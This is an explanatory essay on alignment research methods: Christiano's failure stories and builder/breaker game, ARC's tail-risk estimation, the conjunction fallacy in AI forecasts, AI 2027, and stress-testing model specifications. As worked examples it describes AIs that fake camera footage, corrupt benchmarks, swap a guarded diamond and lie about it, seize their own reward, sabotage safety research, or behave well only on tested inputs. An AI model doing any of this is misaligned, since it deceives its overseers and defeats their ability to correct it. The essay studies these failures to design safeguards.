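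Some of this applies to any method that gives weight to both principles and public opinion. The collective version has the advantage that the screening can be public. Before running a survey, a company could publish the kinds of answers it will exclude and why, and have people from several of the countries concerned review the list. The company would then find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome verdict as prejudice after seeing the results.

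## Failure stories as counterexamples to alignment methods

People may disagree about whether an assistant should help a woman hide her diagnosis, but hardly anyone wants an AI system that deceives its developers and resists correction. When a scenario ends with such a system, people mostly argue about whether a particular training method could produce it. A *failure story* is a step-by-step account of how the method could do so.

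Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), built his research method around such stories. In *My research methodology* (2021), he calls an AI *egregiously misaligned* if it strategically deceives him and resists correction. The assistant that writes the woman's excuse would not qualify, since it hides nothing from its developers and they could retrain it.

### Proposing an algorithm and trying to break it

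Most techniques for preventing egregious misalignment depend on facts that are hard to know in advance, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they get bigger. Christiano wants a training algorithm that works however those facts turn out. It also has to be competitive, which means that the resulting system costs and performs about the same as one trained without the safeguards. Otherwise developers would be tempted to leave the safeguards out. He works roughly as follows:

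1. Propose an algorithm, or a whole family of them.
2. Look for any plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system or can't compete.
3. Add detail to the story until it either still makes sense or contradicts itself or something known about the world.
4. If the story stands, repair or replace the algorithm. If no repair comes to mind, examine the story again, and perhaps state an assumption about the world that would rule it out.
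5. If no story comes to mind, make the algorithm more precise, which makes it easier to attack, and try again.

The search can end with a precise algorithm for which nobody can find a plausible failure story, and developers should then build and test it. It can also end with a general story about why every algorithm fails, which would at least show what a solution has to assume. Christiano put the chance of finding such an algorithm at 25 to 50 percent, though many people thought the task was impossible.

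The work goes quickly because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* similarly wrote that the worst case is often "radically easier to think about" than realistic cases. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned the method into a game between a "builder", who proposes training strategies, and a "breaker", who looks for counterexamples. They also concentrated on the worst case for safety, because a strategy that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another.

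### The faked camera images

Christiano's first example is a system that watches the world through cameras. One model predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for the plan with the highest predicted rating.

In the failure story, the first model becomes better at predicting the world than the human raters. Some plans gain influence in ways the model can predict but people can't recognize, and the system could use that influence to tamper with the cameras. A faked video can look better than any future the system could bring about, so the search picks a plan that secretly gathers resources and fakes the video.

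Christiano then adds details to check whether the story stays plausible. The system might change configuration files in a way that creates a security hole nobody understands, and send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Perhaps its task was to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. None of this contradicts anything he knows, so he concludes that human feedback fails in the worst plausible case and looks for another algorithm.

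He thought this kind of cheating was likely eventually, though far from certain. But the claim being tested is that the algorithm works in *every* plausible situation, so one plausible failure is enough to refute it. The story is a counterexample rather than a forecast, so it doesn't show that human feedback is worse than the alternatives, or that a company shouldn't use it next month. Readers who mistake it for a forecast can easily conclude that researchers are sure AI systems will hack their cameras.

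A commenter on the post compares the method to a technique from programming-language research. Suppose we want an algorithm $x$ that is safe in every situation $y$:

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that, for every } y,\ \text{Safe}(x, y).$$

We can't directly check an algorithm in every situation, so we keep a list of the situations that have broken earlier algorithms. We find an algorithm $x$ that is safe in all of them, then search for a new situation $y$ that breaks it. If we find one, we add it to the list and repeat. A failure story remains useful after we discard the algorithm it refuted, because the next algorithm must be safe in that situation too.

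### A story that contradicted itself

Christiano also has a failure story for the obvious fix, which is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they have missed. The system's model of the world might include off-screen facts, such as what code a computer is running, that the assistants have no practical way to work out. Developers who refuse to use a model they can't check fall behind competitors who use it.

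*Imitative generalization* is an attempt to solve that problem. It searches only among models of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with help, and picks one that seems plausible and lets the person predict the camera images. The hope is that someone who understands the model can also tell whether the cameras have been hacked.

In Christiano's first story against this approach, the AI simulates the world at the level of atoms. The simulation includes the computer that stores the camera images, so the AI can predict the images by reading them off the simulated computer. It never has to work out which atoms make up a person or a camera. A standard way to score a model is to add its prior plausibility to its success at prediction:

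$$\log P(\text{model}) + \log P(\text{images} \mid \text{model}).$$

An account of which atoms make up a person would complicate the model, which lowers the first term, and it wouldn't raise the second because the predictions are already as good as they can be. The search therefore leaves the account out. People end up with a model that predicts the images, but they can't use it to tell whether the images are real.

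This story is inconsistent because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. But Christiano found the same problem in a more realistic version, in which the AI reasons about the world with concepts that are lower-level than ours, or simpler but alien. Translating those concepts into human terms still complicates the model without improving its predictions. He decided this version could probably happen and went back to repairing the algorithm.

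The failure depended on the missing reward for translation, not on the atoms. So when someone finds a mistake in a failure story, they should check whether the mechanism works without the mistaken part. But critics of an alignment method should have to write out the better version of their story, because nobody could ever refute them if they could answer every objection by saying that one surely exists. Christiano's repaired story is much sketchier than the original, and he admits that refining it might reveal other contradictions.

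Another commenter asked why people wouldn't notice that the model leaves out the things they care about and send the AI back to search for a better one. No one in the discussion answered. Sending it back would probably prevent the deception, but if every search ended the same way, the developers would have no usable model. The algorithm would still fail by Christiano's rules because it couldn't compete.

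Christiano and colleagues developed the repaired version using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. They suppose that both the AI and its human supervisors reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables and the probabilities that connect them. The AI's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space but none for the diamond, so a person looking at it can't easily tell whether the diamond is still there. A natural response is to ask the AI for an experiment that would expose any tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that the sensors recording the experiment might have been tampered with too.

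The breaker wins this game only if the AI gives an unambiguously wrong answer about something people easily understand, and knows the answer is wrong. An AI that replaced the diamond with a fake and then reported that the diamond was in the room would meet all these conditions. These conditions exclude borderline cases, about which the players could reasonably disagree, much as Rawls's conditions exclude verdicts from people badly placed to judge.

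### How high to set the bar

In the comments on *My research methodology*, a reader listed five standards that a developer might apply before trusting an alignment method. The table's last column adds what each standard implies for failure stories.

| Standard | When the developer is satisfied | Effect of one failure story |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Someone can tell a story about how the method works | None |
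| Typical-case | After a hard search for failures, failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome | Matters only if it makes failure likely enough |
| Worst-case | After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure | Rules out the method if the story is plausible |
| Ordinary paranoia | Nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure | Rules out the method even if the story is far-fetched |
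| Security mindset | As above, and there is also an argument, from concrete and very likely premises, that the method won't fail | Rules out the method, and having no story isn't enough to accept it |

The reader expected many AI companies to use the first standard and the better ones to use the second. Christiano saw the third and fourth as parts of a spectrum, because the most plausible remaining failure should become less and less plausible as the work continues. He described the fifth as a later stopping point in the same process. If researchers search long enough without finding a failure story, they can ask why none seems possible and try to turn the answer into an argument.

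As stated, the typical-case standard would let a developer accept a 40 percent chance of disaster, so anyone who uses it should at least say what probability of failure is acceptable. The worst-case standard doesn't require choosing that probability, but it depends heavily on what counts as "plausible".

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he could tell when a failure story was compelling enough to send him back to looking for algorithms. People had pointed out early on that one of Christiano's earlier proposals, *iterated amplification*, would struggle with tasks such as translating between two languages when each human helper knew only one of them. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, "so I have a pretty low bar". He said he had probably always been able to tell some story about how amplification might fail, yet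 as late as mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. Even Christiano, then, treated a failure story as a reason to keep changing an algorithm rather than abandon it immediately.

Shah also described a failure story that seems to fit any method. Developers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works in every other circumstance, and then the overlooked one arises. If that counts as a plausible failure, no method can pass. Christiano said he starts from stories like this but then asks what the model learned and why that would lead it to kill people. He might then try to rule out the story by showing that training would have favored a different model that fits the data better or is easier to learn. He stops after a limited number of such questions because nobody can specify a whole model by hand, and he agreed that this takes discretion.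 Shah said he didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions.

A weakness of using failure stories as counterexamples is that when two careful researchers can't agree that a story is plausible, whether it refutes a method depends on who is judging. Asking for more detail is still a good check because it can expose a contradiction, but added detail can't make a story more probable. A research group could also have several people judge the same story separately before dropping a method.

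### Objections to the stories themselves

Christiano's stories involve networks that simulate physics or deduce conclusions from axioms, and he agrees that real networks won't be so tidy. He replies that capable systems will probably do similar things as part of messier reasoning, and that he knows of no alignment method that works *because* a model is complicated. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part with a desirable property but less likely to have it in every part. Christiano and colleagues similarly defend their Bayes nets by arguing that an AI might reason that way at least some of the time, and that a worst-case strategy must work when it does.

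A failure story is a good answer to someone who claims that a method works in the worst case, but someone who claims only that it will work on the networks companies actually train can fairly ask for evidence about those networks. A researcher who insists on answering every story can dismiss a simple approach that an experiment might have shown to work. The builder in the game may respond to a story with an experiment, but results from today's models may not carry over to the much more capable ones that the worst-case standard is mainly for.

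Computer scientists also design algorithms for the worst case, but they can usually write that case down exactly. If an algorithm runs slowly on a particular graph, they can list every point and connection in it for anyone to check. A story about an alignment failure takes place in a whole world, which nobody can write down that way. Christiano concedes that this is a big difference, and that theorists' sense of what counts as a hard case is better grounded than his. But he replies that theorists also often start with something vague, such as a graph made of two dense clusters with a couple of connections between them. Early cryptographers told stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security.

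Wei Dai, another commenter, said the comparison with cryptography had made him more pessimistic and asked why it hadn't done the same for Christiano. Christiano thought that when a practical system with a security proof fails, a theorist could usually have described the attack beforehand, because the proof never covered it. If he is right, these systems fail because people didn't look for the failure story or didn't act on it. Christiano also would not deploy an algorithm just because nobody could break it on paper. Before using it where failure would be catastrophic, he would want proofs of whatever can be proved, deliberate attacks on the system, and tests under training conditions made as bad as the safety argument allows.

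### Scoring methods and naming a task

If two methods both fail in the worst case, a counterexample doesn't show which is better. One proposal for comparing them is to treat risk scenarios as benchmarks and estimate how much each method would reduce the danger in each scenario. One trial used a scenario in which a company trains an AI called Alex on human feedback and connects it to the internet, where Alex takes control of its own reward. The method being tested was to find the internal pattern that accompanies deception and dampen it. This might work if Alex deceives people in much the same way every time. But Alex might learn a separate kind of deception for each subject, and then there would be no single pattern to find.

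The proposal describes two of its own weaknesses. Researchers might tailor their methods to the listed scenarios and miss dangers that nobody listed, and the scores depend on the rater's view of the risks and ability to imagine what training would produce. The scores are therefore meant as a rough way to pick out promising methods. This seems right, especially for totals, because a method that handles nine scenarios out of ten may be no safer than one that handles five if a capable AI would look for the tenth.

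Eliezer Yudkowsky asks people who propose a way to align a very capable AI to say what they want the AI to do. Otherwise they can imagine a powerful system when someone objects that it would be useless, and a weak one when someone objects that it would be dangerous. "Helping with safety research", for example, could mean checking references or designing the next generation of AI. Once the proposer picks a task, critics can ask whether the same system would be both useful and safe.

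A complete proposal that claims to deliver a useful and safe AI can't be judged without knowing the AI's task, because how useful and how safe the AI is both depend on the task. Critics object that nobody asks the inventor of a better password system what people will do with their accounts. That comparison works only for a technique, such as a new way to inspect a network, which can be valuable before anyone knows where it will be used. Whether an author may have good reasons to keep the task vague is a separate question.

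### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

By 2026 the Alignment Research Center was trying to calculate how likely a model is to fail catastrophically. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to do this without finding an input on which the AI behaves badly. Ordinary testing is too weak for this, because a million random tests could turn up no catastrophe even if the true rate were about three in a million. At that rate, a system that handles a billion requests a day would cause about 3,000 catastrophes daily.

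Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, and each has a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, it would take about $10^{18}$ random inputs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could instead estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million tests in total, and multiply the results. This estimate is valid only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher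 than the estimate.

ARC therefore wants to derive its estimates from the workings of the network, without assuming that untested behavior resembles tested behavior. Suppose a network answers 1 on each of a hundred inputs, and nothing known about its structure explains why. An ordinary statistician would infer that it nearly always answers 1. ARC's kind of estimator would count those hundred answers but leave its estimate for all other inputs unchanged. This caution is useful against a deceptive model, which might behave well on exactly the inputs that people test.

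ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. Averaging a network's outputs on $n$ random inputs estimates its mean output with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by $n$. According to the principle, every type of network has a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well in about the same computing time, if given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation could be as long as the network and as incomprehensible to people, since only an algorithm has to read it. The principle is another claim about every case, so a single type of network with no such estimator would refute it. However, ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", which leaves some room to argue about whether a counterexample counts.

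So far the results concern problems much simpler than analyzing a commercial AI model. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a basic kind of network better than random testing does, on average over possible settings of the network's weights. Trained networks have much more structure, and ARC acknowledges in the same piece that it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of finding and using such structure.

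In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before then. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the networks. If ARC's approach fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

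Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of catastrophe. Christiano suggests having it estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model can hide the attempt from investigators, as in the story of the faked camera images. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* mentions a possible remedy, a tool that could detect when a result looks good for the wrong reasons, but its author "can't even begin to articulate" how the tool would work.

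## How added detail changes a story's probability and its persuasiveness

To refute the claim that a method always works, a failure story only has to be possible. Anyone who offers the story as a forecast also needs to give its probability, and adding a detail can never raise that probability. This follows from the *conjunction rule*: the probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one.

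### Multiplying the steps

Take a six-step story about the assistant that should do what its user would approve of after reflection. A company trains it on users' ratings. The assistant learns to please people at the moment they ask. The company releases it without noticing. Users find that "I have thought about this for years" gets them help with a lie. The phrase spreads. The company then takes more than a year to fix the problem. Suppose each step has a probability of 80 percent, given that all the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the whole story is

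$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26.$$

Each step is likely, but the story has only about a one-in-four chance.

Each step's probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps. A phrase that works is much more likely to spread than one that may not. Someone who estimated the chance of spreading without assuming that the phrase works might say 20 percent, and using that figure would cut the combined probability from 26 percent to 7 percent.

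### Why detail persuades

People often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller.

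Adding a plausible cause can also make a story seem more likely. In another problem, 58 percent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29 percent made the error.

Tversky and Kahneman then asked 245 students and 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul to make forecasts for 1983. Some estimated the probability of an outcome, and others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause.

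| Who judged | Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

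Forecasters who rated the invasion and the suspension together gave them more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave the suspension alone. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody saw both versions, so those who rated the suspension alone had no reason to read it as "suspension without an invasion". But mentioning the invasion may have reminded the other group of a route to suspension that their colleagues hadn't considered. If so, the estimate for the suspension alone was too low. The two estimates are inconsistent, but the results don't show which is further off.

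### What people meant by "probability"

Some psychologists think many of these answers aren't errors. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The ‘Conjunction Fallacy’ Revisited*, argue that "probability" can also mean something like plausibility or credibility. The description of Linda is irrelevant if the word is meant mathematically, so a reader can reasonably assume that the experimenter meant something else. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. When the students explained "probability" in their own words, only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

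This explanation works less well for the forecasters, who chose percentages on a numerical scale. It also doesn't explain why 56 percent of people still chose the longer statement about Linda when Tversky and Kahneman asked which one they would bet on for a chance to win $10. But the ambiguity is a good reason to be careful with alignment stories, because a reader who calls one "likely" may only mean that it is coherent.

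Asking for counts instead of probabilities sometimes reduces these errors. In a version of the heart attack problem, the error rate fell from 65 to 25 percent when people were asked how many of 100 men fit each description rather than what percentage did. Ralph Hertwig argued that some of the remaining errors came from the word "and". "Bank tellers and feminists" might include everyone who is either, as "friends and colleagues" does in a party invitation. Kahneman disagreed, so the two designed experiments together and asked Barbara Mellers to run them.

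Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked different groups how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description. Hertwig expected the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the error of judging feminist bank tellers to be more common than bank tellers. It did when people judged only one description, with nearly equal estimates of about 22 feminist bank tellers and 21 bank tellers. When people also judged other categories, such as high school teachers, the error returned, and they estimated 40 feminist bank tellers and 25 bank tellers. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes don't judge by resemblance.

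*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), a replication with 1,032 people, found evidence against the ambiguity explanation. People made the error under both wordings, with estimates of about 19 and 20 feminist bank tellers against 10 bank tellers, even though nobody judged other categories. They didn't make it for a second character, James, whom they had to imagine as an artist and a Republican. The effect is real but depends on the story, so a critic can't assume that detail has inflated everyone's estimate of a particular AI scenario.

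### Imagining and listing outcomes

Thinking an outcome through can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such experiments and suggested that people who explain or imagine an outcome temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. They come away more confident in it, although they have learned nothing new.

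If Koehler is right, writing a failure story could raise the writer's estimate of how likely that failure is, as well as the reader's. To guard against this, the writer can record a probability before starting and spend as much effort on a story in which things go well.

Listing the parts of a general outcome also tends to make it seem more likely. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler called this listing *unpacking*. For example, people tend to give a lower figure for the share of deaths from natural causes than the total they give for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. Philip Tetlock reported a similar problem with scenario exercises in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. After expert forecasters had worked through many possible futures, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. The experts most open to different ideas were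 especially prone to this.

A long list of ways AI could go wrong could lead readers to overestimate the total risk, while people who have never seen such a list may underestimate it. A forecaster should break down the good outcomes as finely as the bad ones, include an "other" category for each, and make the probabilities add up to 100 percent. The estimates will then be consistent with each other, though they may still be wrong.

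### Many routes to one outcome

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that judging by scenarios makes people underrate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Suppose the six steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, are a plan for building AI safely, and the plan fails if any step fails. The chance that it first breaks down at step one is 20 percent, at step two 16 percent, and lower at each later step. A critic could correctly call each failure story improbable, but the plan would still have a 74 percent chance of failing.

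Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes this kind of argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he puts the chance that AGI leads to ruin in our lifetimes above 90 percent. He calls ruin *disjunctive* because any one of several failures is enough to cause it. He argues that avoiding ruin requires solving the technical problem of alignment, having organizations that can manage the technology safely, and finding a way to use it that prevents anyone from destroying the world. Soares believes that most possible outcomes are ruinous and only a narrow range are safe. He was answering people who thought he saw ruin as the narrow range.

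The argument is valid, but its strength depends on how likely each requirement is to be met. If six independent requirements were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 68 percent or less for the chance of ruin to reach 90 percent. One critic objected that the post often states what Soares believes but gives few mechanisms or counterarguments. The requirements may also depend on each other, since a world competent enough to solve alignment is more likely to have well-run organizations. Three requirements at 50 percent each leave a 12.5 percent chance of success if they are independent, but a 50 percent chance if they always succeed or fail together.

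Ruin can also be described as requiring several conditions. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) claims that an AI capable of scientific research could quickly outperform humans, and calls this claim disjunctive because any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. But the essay's overall argument also requires that such systems not value human survival and that they want to kill everyone if they can. Having many routes to superhuman ability can't make up for a low probability of either condition, so calling an outcome disjunctive doesn't show that it is likely.

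A planner has to distinguish between routes to equally bad outcomes, because a measure that makes one route less likely can make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out that restricting access to powerful AI may reduce some risks but make it easier for a few people to concentrate power.

### AI 2027 as a forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed story about AI. In it, AIs learn to automate AI research and become superhuman during 2027. China steals the leading American company's model. The AIs then show signs of sabotaging safety research, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing, and misaligned AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other it slows down and keeps its AIs under control.

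*AI 2027* called its scenario a "best guess" and gave its goal as "predictive accuracy", while acknowledging that the scenario was one of many possible futures. A note added later to prevent misunderstandings explained that, at publication, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four-fifths of the possibilities. That is a much weaker claim than "best guess" suggests, and many people who read only the story would have missed it.

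Eli Lifland, another author, explained on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. For example, they had to give the AIs specific goals, although he recalled thinking those goals were perhaps 10 or 20 percent likely. The bioweapon in the racing ending was also only one possible mechanism. He thinks takeover is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs, so doubts about the bioweapon barely weaken the prediction of takeover.

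Lifland also explained why they couldn't simply choose the likeliest event at every point. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each month of something extraordinary. The most probable single history has no such event in any month. But over three years the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.97^{36} \approx 0.67.$$

A story made only of likely events would be unusually calm. The authors tried to avoid this, but Lifland thought they probably hadn't done enough.

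The forecasting company FutureSearch built its own versions of the scenario's timeline models and expected superhuman coders to arrive later, citing research bottlenecks, the labs' commercial incentives and government intervention. These obstacles are a better objection than the story's many details, because they would delay most fast scenarios. FutureSearch's forecasters also found the scenario farfetched, but a year later one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

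Detailed predictions are easier to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with the events of 2025. The project, which the scenario's authors run, found that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
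| Best score on a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025, for OpenAI |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75 percent, but 7 of them concern computing power, so the project averaged by category instead. Some qualitative grades are also debatable. For example, the scenario said companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader complained that it never defined the word.

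The forecasters behind the scenario moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. From that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November.

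Events also surprised forecasters other than those who wrote the scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had predicted even slower progress. Experienced forecasters' view that a scenario was farfetched was therefore weak evidence that its pace was too fast. The record so far provides much less evidence about either ending, because an AI's speed at research doesn't show what goals it will have.

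## Scenario tests of written principles and of models

AI companies forecast how their models will behave, and they also write down how the models should behave in a document called a *specification*, which they use in training. Scenarios can reveal that the written principles give no clear answer, or that the model doesn't follow a clear one.

### Values, rules and examples

The current version of OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, dates from October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, so OpenAI reorganized the document around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency, and act with care. A "chain of command" deals with conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries,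 developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

In one scenario, a woman asks an assistant for an excuse to hide her diagnosis from her husband. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves, which favors helping her. Care means attending to the circumstances of those affected, including her husband. Honesty, in the same summary, means being truthful about what the model itself knows and does, so it may not cover a lie the woman tells. The chain of command doesn't help resolve the case either, because the husband hasn't given any instructions.

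Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic thinks a model that understands the reasons behind a principle can apply it to new situations, while a specific rule can go wrong in circumstances nobody anticipated. It grants that rules make a model's actions more predictable and testable, and keeps a few "hard constraints" for high-stakes behavior that Claude should never engage in. For everything else, Anthropic gives Claude factors and priorities to weigh, and compares this to trusting experienced professionals instead of giving them checklists. Yuval Shany points out that the document also defines its terms, ranks its priorities and works through multiple examples (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

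The two companies' approaches have become more similar. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules in October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and both companies now ask their models to use judgment within firm limits. This makes their specifications harder to test. A tester can count how often a model breaks a rule, but judging how it weighs several factors also requires a view about the right way to weigh them.

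Examples can supply some of that view. An example in a specification is a case judgment that the developer has already accepted, and it shows how broadly a vague principle is meant to apply. But an easy case isn't much use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. If the woman wanted help poisoning her husband, several of the five values would forbid it, and the example would reveal nothing about how to rank them. Her actual request would be a better example because the values conflict.

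### Generating conflicts between values

By February 2025, OpenAI was collecting prompts to test how well its models followed each principle in the Model Spec. Testing principles one at a time can miss conflicts between them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for those conflicts on a very large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*.

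They began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) wrote requests that set the values in each pair against each other. They also had the models write versions in which the user already leaned strongly toward one value. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs.

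After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, Zhang and colleagues had more than 410,000 scenarios. Many were similar, so the researchers selected a varied subset of 300,000 and tested twelve models on it: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

To measure disagreement, they had Claude 4 Opus describe a range of possible replies to each request, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favoring it. It then matched each model's actual reply to a point on this scale, and did the same for the other value in the pair. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations:

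$$D = \max(\mathrm{SD}_1, \mathrm{SD}_2).$$

Suppose the diagnosis case sets patient privacy against honesty in marriage, and five models score 6, 6, 5, 1 and 0 on privacy. The standard deviation is about 2.6, and Zhang and colleagues counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the range of the scores, so one of 1.5 or more means that at least two models are at least three points apart. For example, one might strongly favor privacy while another is neutral.

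At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. These totals don't show how often models disagree this much in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke disagreement.

### Disagreement and violations

The researchers next asked whether disagreement indicated problems in the Model Spec, then the only detailed specification available to the public. They gave three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the whole document and had each judge whether replies from the five OpenAI models complied with it. A reply counted as flagged if most judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column below covers 1,000 scenarios, and the last row is calculated from the other two.

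| | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five replies flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five replies flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| All five flagged, as a share of scenarios with any reply flagged | 4.6% | 5.9% | 6.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report that all five OpenAI models violated their specification together 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where disagreement was high. The lower figure comes from rates of 5.1 percent with high disagreement and 1.1 percent with low disagreement. The higher figure comes from sorting scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. Judges flagged all five replies in 9.7 percent of high-disagreement scenarios and 0.7 percent of low-disagreement ones.

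They argue that this reveals faults in the specification. If the text is clear and five models' replies differ widely, at least one reply should be acceptable. When all five fail, the text may leave no acceptable reply. The argument is reasonable for a single scenario, but the table supports it less strongly than "5 to 13 times" suggests. Among scenarios where judges flagged at least one reply, the share where they flagged all five barely rises with disagreement among the models. Most of the increase comes from a rise in failures of every sort, which we would expect when replies differ widely.

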